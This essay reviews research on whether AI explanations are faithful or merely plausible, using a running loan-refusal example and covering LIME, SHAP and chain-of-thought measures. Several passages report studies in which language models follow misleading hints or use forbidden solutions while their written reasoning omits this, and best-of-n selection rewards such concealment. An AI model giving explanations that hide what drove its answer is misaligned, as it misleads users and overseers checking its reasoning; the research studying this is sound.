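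This explains well why removal tests disagree. The conclusion that everyone shares one idea of faithfulness is less secure, because the framework admits only measures based on the model's outputs for altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation has a different idea of faithfulness, and none of the eight measures tests for that. Shanklin and colleagues mention this possibility and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

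Measures for chains of thought also disagree. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 language models changed its answer to match a misleading hint, and checked whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. A different language model, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just a passing mention, put it at 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when measured by the search and panel together, but seventh when measured by the stricter judge.

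The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, where the panel's method counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and the stricter judge counted 53.9%. The panel's method accepted 883 cases that the judge rejected, while the judge accepted only 2 that the panel's method rejected. Mentioning a hint is evidently much more common than presenting it as a reason.

Progress on one measure also does not guarantee progress on another. Sun and her colleagues trained models to do better on a chosen measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a measure based on how much a model's answers shift when its chain of thought is removed. Of two models, this measure gave the lower rank to the one that was more faithful by an independent criterion.

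Someone who calls an explanation unfaithful should therefore name the measure and, if it is a removal test, say what replaced the removed inputs. The first lender's "missed payment" is unfaithful by all three formulas, so that judgment doesn't depend on which one is used. The second lender's is unfaithful only if the applicant understood it to mean that she would have got the loan with a clean record.

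### Predicting the model and describing its steps

Another approach is to test whether explanations make a model more simulatable, meaning that people can better predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation of that output, and then predict what the model will do when the input changes. The researchers first measured how well people predicted without explanations, because some outputs are easy to guess. LIME improved predictions in both tests on tabular data, but no method clearly improved them in both tests on text.

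*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judges explanations by their generality and precision. An explanation is general if it lets people predict the model's output for many other inputs, and precise if those predictions are correct. If a lender tells an applicant "We refused you because of your application", the explanation has almost no generality. "We refuse everyone with debts" is very general, but it is imprecise if the lender ignores small debts.

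Researchers disagree about whether simulatability is a kind of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also starts from the principle that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and scores explanations by the share of the possible improvement in prediction they deliver. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) instead describes simulatability as a shift away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness. It also warns that a language model used as the observer can bypass the explanation.

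An observer can also fail to predict a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the model's explanation. In an example that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by giving the weight of each. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is faithful, the observer also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

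An explanation can be right about how the model will behave, which inputs mattered, or what steps the model went through, but being right about one does not guarantee being right about the others. For example, if a lender's model refuses applicants from a certain postcode where most people have low incomes, "low income" may predict the refusals fairly well even if the model does not use income as an input. The error would show when the first wealthy person from that postcode applied.

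Errors about the steps can be impossible to detect from behaviour. Suppose the second lender's program checks debts first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse. It refuses the applicant over her debts and never reaches her payment record. The lender tells her the full rule but adds that the program looked at her payment record first. She can now predict every decision the program will make, but the account of its steps is false. A program that did check payments first would give the same output for every applicant, so no test that compares only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two. Similarly, a person who believed that a Pizza network adds angles would predict its sums correctly.

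Sun reports a related objection to tests that compare a language model's written explanations with its answers. Critics argue that these tests check only whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether the same internal computation produced the answer and the explanation. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone deciding whether to reapply for a loan needs to know how the lender will behave and which inputs to change. An investigator checking whether a model considered something it should have ignored may need to know the steps of the computation.

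### Faithful to the model, not to the world

Even an explanation that gets all three right describes only the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine scientists who train a model to predict a phenomenon and then explain the model to learn about the phenomenon. Reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both would not show that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. A faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but testing that hypothesis takes outside evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory.

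## Plausibility, and why it is not evidence of faithfulness

Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is easier to measure than faithfulness because measuring it requires no knowledge of the model. Researchers either ask people to rate explanations or check how closely an explanation matches a person's, for example by counting the highlighted words the two share. Plausibility was the most common criterion among 181 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and tested it quantitatively, with 68 measuring it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) takes these figures from a review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which also relays warnings against confusing plausibility with correctness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) still lists plausibility among the qualities explanations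 should have.

Neither way of measuring plausibility is precise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical jargon may convince a layperson even when a doctor would spot the mistake. People also explain the same decision differently, especially on subjective questions such as whether a message is hate speech, so a match with one person's explanation may be weak evidence of plausibility.

### Four combinations

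The first lender's model adds up points and refuses anyone who scores below 0. Its decisions can illustrate every combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "Your income was too low", to someone typical except for a very low income (3 − 4 = −1) | "You recently missed a payment", to the applicant whose postcode decided her refusal |
| **Implausible** | "Your postcode", to that same applicant | "You have been in your job too long", to that same applicant, whose long employment raised her score |

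She would probably dismiss the remark about her job, so it would do little harm. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who consults a program's prediction of whether someone will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the program's reasoning.

They also argue that people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing it with a human explanation does not help either, because people mark the passages that support the right answer, while a faithful explanation of a mistake has to show how the model reached the wrong answer.

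### Descriptive and persuasive strategies

Herman distinguished two strategies for explaining a model. The descriptive strategy is to choose a readable form, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions), and make the explanation as faithful to the model as that form allows. The persuasive strategy is to give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or abilities. "Persuasive" does not imply bad intent here, since Herman counted even shortening an explanation as persuasive.

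She worried about what happens when researchers choose between methods by testing them on people. People understand and trust explanations better when these match their expectations, so a method that matches wrong expectations can outscore a more faithful one. Researchers publish and imitate the methods with the best scores, so the whole field could drift towards explanations people like without anyone intending it.

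Herman presented this as a risk and offered no data. She proposed two remedies. In the first, researchers would build the most faithful tree they could, perhaps 40 levels deep, and test it against the model. They would then cut it to 10 levels for the user, and could measure separately how much faithfulness the cut had lost. In the second, designers would give the user's expectations an explicit weight in the formula that produces the explanation, so that they could control how much those expectations influenced it.

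Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found a related effect with a program as the judge. They gave a language model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and a reward model (a program trained to score how good responses seem) picked the best from the text alone. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that acknowledged using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%. Replacing the solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 15 points, so the book had evidently influenced many of the answers.

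That gap was 18.8 points before the reward model made its choices, so selection did not increase the model's reliance on the book. In a second task, the model had to choose between male and female pronouns without relying on stereotypes about professions. There, selection did increase the model's reliance on forbidden information, raising the effect of the profession on the model's answers from 7.6 points to 20.9, while acknowledgments rose by only 7 points. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the number of misleading explanations by also telling the reward model whether the answer depended on the forbidden information.

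### The punctuation heat map

Instead of asking people what they think of explanations, researchers can measure whether the explanations help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg devised a thought experiment to show that this does not test faithfulness either. A program labels texts and displays a heat map, which colours the words that supposedly mattered most. When the label is right, the heat map colours random content words, such as nouns and verbs. When the label is wrong, it colours random punctuation. Users find the coloured words more convincing than the coloured punctuation, so they tend to accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones, even though the heat map doesn't show how the program chose them.

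Suppose the program labels 80 of 100 texts correctly and a user working alone would get 70% right. If she always follows the program, she gets 80 right. If the heat maps lead her to accept the 80 correct labels and judge the other 20 texts herself, she gets about 14 of those right, for a total of 94. The heat maps improve her decisions even though they show nothing true about how the program chose its labels.

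The example is extreme, because a program that could tell which labels were wrong could change them. But Jacovi and Goldberg note that any correlation between the explanations' plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' decisions, so better decisions are not sufficient evidence of faithfulness. The heat map is still useful for warning users that a label may be wrong. It becomes harmful when someone relies on it for another purpose, such as checking whether the program uses words it should ignore.

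It could even help people predict the program's output, which is one test of simulatability. A user who knows the right label and sees content words coloured can infer that the program chose that label.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, showed how much people's beliefs can affect such tests. Participants read a question and a passage and predicted which words a model would pick out as the answer. One model usually answered well. Another chose the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Without explanations, participants predicted the second model's answer only 16% of the time and chose the true answer 48% of the time.

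The researchers then compared two methods that highlight the words to which a model's output is most sensitive. With the good model, participants predicted correctly 84% of the time using integrated gradients and 79% using plain gradients. With the rule-following model, plain gradients did better, at 69% against 58%. Testing only the good model would have favored integrated gradients, partly because participants could often predict correctly by answering the question themselves.

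### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose or tune explanation methods for plausibility, even if the explanations are reasonably faithful. They examine six reasons for doing so and find all of them inadequate.

People can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. Jin and colleagues show this with an example, in reply to the argument that plausible explanations are easier to understand. In their example, a model recognises a bee by the flower in the picture. A heat map over the flower is puzzling, but adding a caption that describes the flower makes it clear what the model relied on. The explanation is still implausible, because a flower is a bad reason for calling an insect a bee.

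Another argument for plausible explanations is that they make a model more transparent. Jin and colleagues reply that plausibility compares an explanation with what people would say, whereas faithfulness compares it with the model. They argue that, for a given explanation, we can learn nothing about one from the other. This is true only if people's reasoning and the model's have nothing in common besides the explanation, but they often share more. For example, a model trained on repayment records has probably learned, as loan officers have, that missed payments matter. An explanation that cites a missed payment is then more likely to be faithful than one that cites the applicant's star sign. But this inference assumes that the model reasons much as people do, which is often what the explanation was meant to check, and it will fail when the model has learned something people would find strange.

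The argument about trust assumes that people accept a prediction more readily if its explanation is plausible. In a study by the same researchers, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with help from an AI model and rated how closely each heat map matched their own judgment. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. This is weak evidence that plausibility causes acceptance, because a surgeon who had already reached the AI's conclusion would probably have rated its heat map higher.

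If the premise is true, plausible explanations can do harm as well as good. Jin and colleagues consider a person who either accepts the AI's answer or uses her own. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, she accepts its right and wrong answers equally often, and the pair's accuracy is

p × (the AI's accuracy) + (1 − p) × (her accuracy),

where p is the probability that she accepts. This is an average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. If the AI is 80% accurate and she is 70% accurate, together they get 80% at most. Suppose instead that explanations are more plausible when the AI is right, so that she accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is then

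0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.874,

which is better than either of them alone. The proof assumes that her acceptance depends only on plausibility. Someone who followed the AI only when she was unsure of her own answer might beat both accuracies without any explanation.

People normally expect a convincing explanation to accompany a correct conclusion. Jin and colleagues had earlier tested this expectation on two medical imaging tasks and found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. They also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans and found that methods whose heat maps were more plausible on average also gave plausible explanations for wrong predictions more often. This is almost inevitable if plausibility is unrelated to correctness. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, because the methods also differed in faithfulness,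 the comparison does not show whether the same would hold among equally faithful methods.

They accept that training a model to have plausible explanations may teach it to use the same features as people do. But changing only the explanation method teaches the model nothing. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, and it would be odd to choose a telescope because it shows what we expected to see.

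They propose making explanations more plausible when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The punctuation heat map does this perfectly, so the proposal is safe only when combined with their other requirement, that explanations be truthful.

### What has to make sense to the reader

Defenders of plausibility can reply that a faithful explanation is useless to someone who can't understand it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as a prerequisite for usefulness. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works. It suggests that they may benefit more from explanations that fit their context, but adds that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful or true.

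A reader's other knowledge also affects whether an explanation seems plausible. If a lender says it refused a loan because of a missed payment, and the applicant knows someone who missed one and still got a loan, she may reject a true explanation because it leaves out the other conditions.

These points support a weaker requirement than plausibility. The reader must understand what the explanation claims but doesn't have to think the reason is a good one. An applicant can understand that she was refused because of her postcode and still be outraged. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) also treats understandability as independent of faithfulness and calls for explanations to have both.

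Readers can also misunderstand a faithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) examined systems in which one component highlights some words of a text and a second component makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the second component provably received nothing else. But the first component could make the decision itself and encode it in the highlights, for instance by highlighting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. On film reviews, a program given only the pattern of one system's highlights, and none of the words, matched that system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accepted definition of faithfulness did not rule out such a code, though this result does not prove that the system used one.

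Making the highlights more plausible would not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that wrongly classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the decision. The system's first component was trained to imitate highlights made by people. People would avoid giving such a reason, so the component highlights the word "disappointed" instead. The second component then returns the answer that the first had already determined. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

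Jacovi and Goldberg propose that designers start with what an explanation will lead readers to believe about how the system decided. Someone who sees highlighted words may suppose that the system summarised the text and then decided, or that it decided first and then looked for supporting evidence. A faithful explanation is "human-aligned" if the system works the way readers suppose. To make the second belief true, Jacovi and Goldberg have the system decide from the full text, select some words, and check that those words alone lead to the same decision.

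The first lender's "missed payment" would fail this check, as it failed the sufficiency test. But "disappointed" would pass if it were enough for a negative verdict by itself, and the reader still would not learn about Iran. Jacovi and Goldberg guarantee only that the highlighted words support the decision, and do not claim that they are all the evidence the system used. Such an explanation misleads a reader who assumes it is complete.

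### Acting on an explanation

The position paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues adds a third quality, actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They take the idea from Orgad and colleagues, who call research into a model's workings actionable if it guides decisions beyond that research, such as whether to override a prediction. In an older, narrower sense, an explanation is actionable if it helps a person see what to change to get a different result.

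Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models' self-explanations are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. They say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they do not offer actionability as a substitute for faithfulness. Yet they also recommend that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments, rather than value them for revealing how the model reached its conclusion.

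These two positions are compatible if they apply to different kinds of action. A doctor who reads that a shadow on a scan suggests a tumour can examine the shadow herself, whether or not it influenced the model. The refused applicant can't check the lender's explanation. If the lender blames a missed payment that didn't affect the decision, she may build up a clean payment record and be refused again.

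## Does selection cost fidelity? The argument and its objections

The worry about human-like explanations is that they mislead people about AI models, as the lender misled the applicant who cleared her payment record for nothing. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A model's output usually depends on many factors.
2. People choose which factors to mention partly by criteria other than how much each one influenced the output.
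3. An explanation chosen in this way can therefore leave out a decisive factor.
4. Hearers take the factors they hear about to be the whole story, or at least the main part of it.

The conclusion is that selective explanations can give hearers a false picture of what decided the output. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

The first lender's model shows how it can happen. Suppose that four in ten applicants live in the same postcode as the woman the lender refused, and that one in ten has recently missed a payment. The missed payment is both unusual and against the rules, so by the criteria in Miller's survey, someone explaining her refusal would probably cite it and leave out the postcode, which so many applicants share. If she clears her record and reapplies, her score is still only −1, and the lender refuses her again.

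### Omission, substitution and invention

Omission leaves an explanation true but partial. Substitution is worse, because it presents a minor cause as the main one. Invention cites a cause that played no part. The same sentence can be an omission for one applicant and a substitution for another. A second applicant who is just like the first but has a typical income would score 3 − 2 − 4 + 1 = −2.

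| | What the lender says | Role of the cited cause | If the applicant fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "You recently missed a payment", to the second applicant | Decisive, as was her postcode | Score rises to 0: approve |
| Substitution | "You recently missed a payment", to the first applicant | Lowered her score but was not decisive | Score rises to −1: refuse |
| Invention | "You owe too much on your credit cards", to the first applicant | None, because the model does not use card debt | Score stays at −3: refuse |

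The second applicant does not learn that her postcode was also decisive, but she can act on what she hears and get the loan. The first applicant hears the same words. The missed payment did count against her, but the explanation misleads her by suggesting that it decided the outcome.

The argument from selection covers omission and substitution but not invention. An explainer who invents a cause is guessing or lying rather than choosing among the decision's real causes.

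### Every explanation loses something

Explanations can help people, who cannot extract everything from a model's inputs by themselves. The argument might still seem to count against every explanation, however the explainer chose the causes. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction cannot contain any information that those lack. An ideal reasoner who already had the inputs and the prediction, and knew how they related to the facts, would decide no better with the explanation.

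Completeness is therefore a matter of degree, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) also treats it that way. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the loss as the amount of information needed to correct the explanation so that it matches the model. They then look for the simplest explanation that meets a faithfulness threshold set by the user.

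But two equally short explanations can leave out different information. "Your postcode" and "your missed payment" each name one of the lender's four inputs. If the first applicant hears about her postcode, she can correctly predict that a typical postcode would have got her the loan. If she hears about the missed payment instead, she will wrongly predict that a clean record would have been enough. The argument requires only that everyday criteria sometimes pick the worse explanation.

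With four inputs, the lender could print the whole list of points instead of choosing among them. This works because each input always moves the score by the same amount. In many models the inputs interact, so a full account has to cover combinations of them, and 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations. The researcher Ulrike Luxburg concluded in a talk, according to a blog post by Jessica Hullman, that explanation methods have useful guarantees only for simple models, which hardly need explaining. For a complex model, a SHAP list averages over so many combinations that it may mean very little.

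### Choosing causes for the hearer's sake

Criteria that ignore the size of a cause's influence may still help the hearer. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the hearer achieve his goals. In one of their examples, a thatched house catches fire during a drought. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought, but a man wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof gains more from hearing about the thatch.

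Often the speaker does not know what the hearer has to decide. For such cases, Harding and her co-authors imagine a game in which the hearer chooses one factor to change, without knowing which situation he will face, and wins if the change alters the outcome. Suppose he faces applicants with a typical income and long employment, whom the first lender refuses only if they have both the postcode and a missed payment. If these two factors are independent, he wins by changing the payment record for the 40% of applicants who have the postcode, but by changing the postcode for only the 10% who have missed a payment. The rarer cause is more useful to know about, which may be why people tend to cite it when an outcome needed both.

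If either factor were enough for a refusal, changing the payment record would alter 60% of decisions and changing the postcode would alter 90%. The more common cause would then be the more useful one, and people's preference also switches to the more common cause in such cases.

This defence works for the second applicant but not for the first. Given the first applicant's low income, her postcode is enough for a refusal, so her payment record makes no difference. Someone who knew the model and wanted to help her would not mention the missed payment. The findings about unusual causes do not predict that people would mention it, since those findings concern causes without which the outcome would not have occurred. A person who cites it anyway must be relying on something else, such as a general belief that lenders care about missed payments.

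Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who knows all the causes and wants only to help, though they say future work could drop both assumptions. A lender may fit neither description. According to Hullman, Luxburg pointed out that a company has little motive to give a rejected applicant the real reason, because the applicant could then change her details just enough to get a different decision. Explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, so the company can pick an explanation that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters.

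Even an informed and helpful speaker may leave out too much. In another example from Harding and her co-authors, two roommates both drank Bob's milk, and he wants to confront whoever is responsible. Naming both would help him most, but the speaker in their model will name only one if the longer answer takes enough extra effort.

### Complete answers to narrower questions

An explanation can leave out a decisive factor and still answer the hearer's question completely. Suppose the first applicant asks why the lender refused her but not the neighbour who shares her postcode. Her missed payment and low income account for the whole difference between their scores, so an answer that cites only those two factors is complete, even if her postcode was also decisive.

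This defence depends on the hearer knowing what the comparison is. Most people ask only "Why did you refuse me?", which lets the lender choose the foil. The lender can then keep any factor out of the answer by comparing the applicant with someone who shares that factor. A lender that did not want to discuss postcodes could compare every applicant with a successful one from the same postcode.

Comparing the applicant with the neighbour does not justify citing the missed payment alone, because her low income would have led to a refusal even if she had not missed the payment.

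### What people infer from silence

People know that explanations are partial, so nobody who hears that a short circuit caused a fire concludes that the fire needed no oxygen. But this knowledge doesn't fully protect them from being misled, because they also think about why the speaker chose one cause and not another. Harding and her co-authors imagine that Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. Charlie is cross, and Bob asks their friend Alice why. "Because you were late", she says. Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but now he can infer that forgetting the birthday was not, because Alice would have mentioned it.

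The same reasoning misleads the first loan applicant. If the lender cites only the missed payment, she can infer that nothing else mattered enough to mention. Harding and colleagues also cite evidence that when a speaker chooses the more unusual of two causes, hearers can infer that the outcome needed both. The applicant might therefore conclude that a clean record would have got her the loan. Both inferences are reasonable when the speaker is informed and helpful, but they fail here because the lender is not. So the premise about hearers does not assume they are naive.

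### Useful falsehoods in science

A false picture may sometimes be worth having. Scientists deliberately include falsehoods in their theories, which philosophers call idealization. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc explanations on similar grounds. He argues that people can understand a model without a perfectly faithful explanation of it, and that methods like LIME simplify the model to highlight the factors that made a difference.

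Sullivan (2024) takes up this comparison in *SIDEs* and asks what separates a successful idealization from a deceptive one. In 2021, the Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 kilometres to save computation, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the cutoff did not last. The ideal gas law is a more successful idealization because it distorts only what makes almost no difference. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles hardly affect the relations the law describes.

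Sullivan suggests several ways to test whether an AI explanation also distorts only what makes no difference. One is to remove the factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant, in any combination, and check that the decision stays the same. We can try this on three explanations of the first applicant's refusal:

- "Your missed payment" fails, because removing the postcode gets her the loan.
- "Your postcode" also fails. It was decisive, but removing her low income and her missed payment together would have raised her score to 0.
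- "Your postcode and your missed payment" passes. It leaves out her low income and her long employment, and without one or both of these she would have scored −2, −4 or −3.

An explanation can therefore be short, pass a strict test and still mention the familiar cause, as long as it also mentions the postcode. An explanation that cites only the missed payment has the same fault as the nitrogen model, because it attributes one source's effect to another.

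Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to explanation methods. She accepts that LIME and SHAP aim to isolate the factors that make a difference, but she thinks Fleisher did not show that they succeed. Judging from the available evidence, she thought both methods and counterfactual explanations were at considerable risk of failing. She notes that people who use the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Most people who read AI explanations know much less about the model, so an explanation has to make its limits clear.

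Philosophers disagree about how much truth an explanation needs. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes truth as essential to scientific explanation but thinks explanations of AI are a different kind of thing. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows a more lenient standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, under which a theory need not be literally true if it fits what people can observe and is useful in practice. The substitution fails even by this standard, because anyone who reran the lender's model with a clean payment record would observe another refusal.

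### Explanations for a purpose

How accurate an explanation needs to be may depend on what people will use it for. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman argues that anyone proposing a new explanation method should name a task it improves. She adds that a guarantee of faithfulness may or may not help people use an explanation.

Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. In their medical example, a doctor must decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not performing one scores 0.5. They used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate that an ideal reasoner with the patient data would score about 0.12 higher on average than one who made the same choice for every patient. They also compared four kinds of explanation and found that examples of similar patients carried more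 of the information needed for this decision than LIME or SHAP did, although all four carried much less than the patient data.

By this measure, the same sentence can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. "You recently missed a payment" helps the second applicant get a loan, but it does not help a regulator who wants to know whether the lender uses postcodes. Sullivan makes a similar point about recourse, which is advice on how to reverse a decision. The biggest factor in the decision may be something the applicant cannot change, such as her race. Sullivan thinks the advice may legitimately leave that factor out, but only if the lender makes clear that the advice does not explain why it made the decision.

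The first applicant's explanation still fails, because it does not help her get a loan either. The defence also assumes that someone can identify the hearer's purpose in advance, but an explanation may change that purpose. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If she would regret it because the physics department mistreats women, some students might sign up out of indignation. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns about the postcode may decide to complain instead of reapplying. A lender that assumes she only wants to know how to qualify takes that choice away from her.

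### Is there a dilemma?

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) present the conflict as a more fundamental dilemma between faithfulness and what they call situated intelligibility, which is roughly whether an explanation makes sense to people in the situation where they need it. An explanation that is faithful to the model may seem arbitrary to its readers. If it makes sense to them because it follows human habits of explanation, nobody knows how well it matches what the model did.

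The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees mentioned cues such as excessive detail and repeated urging to buy. The researchers wrote such cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which labelled reviews as real or fake and explained its labels in the same terms. One explanation noted that a reviewer had described a product both as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a son. The researchers then asked 166 people to compare these explanations with words highlighted by a different program that detects fake reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written explanation much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust.

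Naveed and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of either kind of explanation, and they did not design their instructions to reproduce ChatGPT's actual grounds for its labels. The two kinds also differed in format and came from different programs. People clearly preferred the written explanations, but this does not show that they disliked the highlighting because it was faithful. A faithful explanation in plain prose might have done just as well. For the first loan applicant, "your postcode and your missed payment" is both faithful and easy to understand.

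Their own solution, "double accountability", also assumes that one explanation can serve both purposes. It tests whether an explanation fits the model's decision procedure and whether it fits evidence that people can assess for themselves. The remark about the two gifts fits the evidence well, since anyone can find the contradiction in the review, but we don't know whether ChatGPT relied on that contradiction.

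For some decisions, however, the dilemma is real. Suppose a lender's model starts at a score of 3 and refuses an applicant because 30 small deductions of 0.11 each bring her to −0.3. Removing any one deduction would not change the decision, but removing any three would get her the loan. To pass Sullivan's test, an explanation would have to name at least 28 of the 30. The lender could truthfully say that many small things added up, but that would not give the applicant the one or two causes that people usually look for. If the lender named one or two anyway, the applicant would probably overestimate how much they mattered.

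### The version that survives

The original argument is too broad. When a few factors determine an outcome, an explainer can select only those factors without leaving out anything the hearer needs. Even omitting a decisive factor can be harmless, as it was for the second applicant, who only wanted a loan.

A narrower argument survives the objections. People choose causes partly because they are unusual, controllable or familiar, and such causes may not be the ones that determined the outcome the hearer is asking about. If the explainer does not check these causes against the model and the hearer cannot, the hearer may form a false belief about what would have changed the output. The argument is strongest for substitution and for decisions that depend on many small factors.

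The narrower argument allows the explainer to use everyday criteria to choose among explanations that are faithful enough. For the first applicant, "your postcode and your low income" and "your postcode and your missed payment" both pass Sullivan's test. The lender could reasonably choose the second because the applicant can do more about missed payments than about her income, as long as it also tells her that a clean record would not be enough.

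## Omission in post-hoc explanations

LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input influenced the output, without people's preference for causes that are unusual, controllable or familiar. They can therefore reveal reasons that someone choosing a plausible explanation would leave out. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME showed that the program had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

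These methods still leave out causes, because their designers have to decide what to compare and how much to report. A reader who sees only the explanation may not know that anyone made these decisions.

### What LIME's settings leave out

LIME starts by dividing the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. These parts need not be the inputs the model uses, and LIME's explanation cannot include anything they do not capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label.

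LIME tests altered copies of the case. One setting controls how much less a copy counts as it gets further from the original. Another setting, K, is the maximum number of parts in the explanation. LIME picks up to K parts and calculates weights only for those.

With K set to 1, LIME would explain the first loan applicant's refusal by her postcode, which is a decisive factor, but she would not learn that a typical income and a clean payment record would together have got her the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can also estimate how well its simple sum matches the model on the altered copies, and that users could see this estimate. They could at least tell from a poor match that something was missing.

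### Two methods, two sets of reasons

A list of the most important factors depends on how the method measures importance. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model that adds up points for risk. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the credit one already has) together add 4 points, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 points and credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see the applicant's record) add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with more than 6 points. An applicant with all four problems has 9.5, so the lender refuses them.

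SHAP averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be revealed. Whichever of the two interacting factors comes second adds the 4 points, and each comes second in half of the orders, so SHAP credits each with 2. LIME's scores depend on its distance setting. If only the closest copies count, LIME compares the applicant with copies that each lack one problem, and credits each interacting factor with the full 4 points.

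| Factor | SHAP | LIME, closest copies only | Score and decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 5.5, approve |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5, approve |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 6.5, refuse |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7, refuse |

If the lender reports the top two factors, SHAP gives late payments and inquiries, while LIME gives credit history and utilisation. SHAP's list omits both decisive factors, even though its four numbers are correct averages. Reporting all four would show that credit history and utilisation also mattered, but not that fixing either one would have been enough to change the decision.

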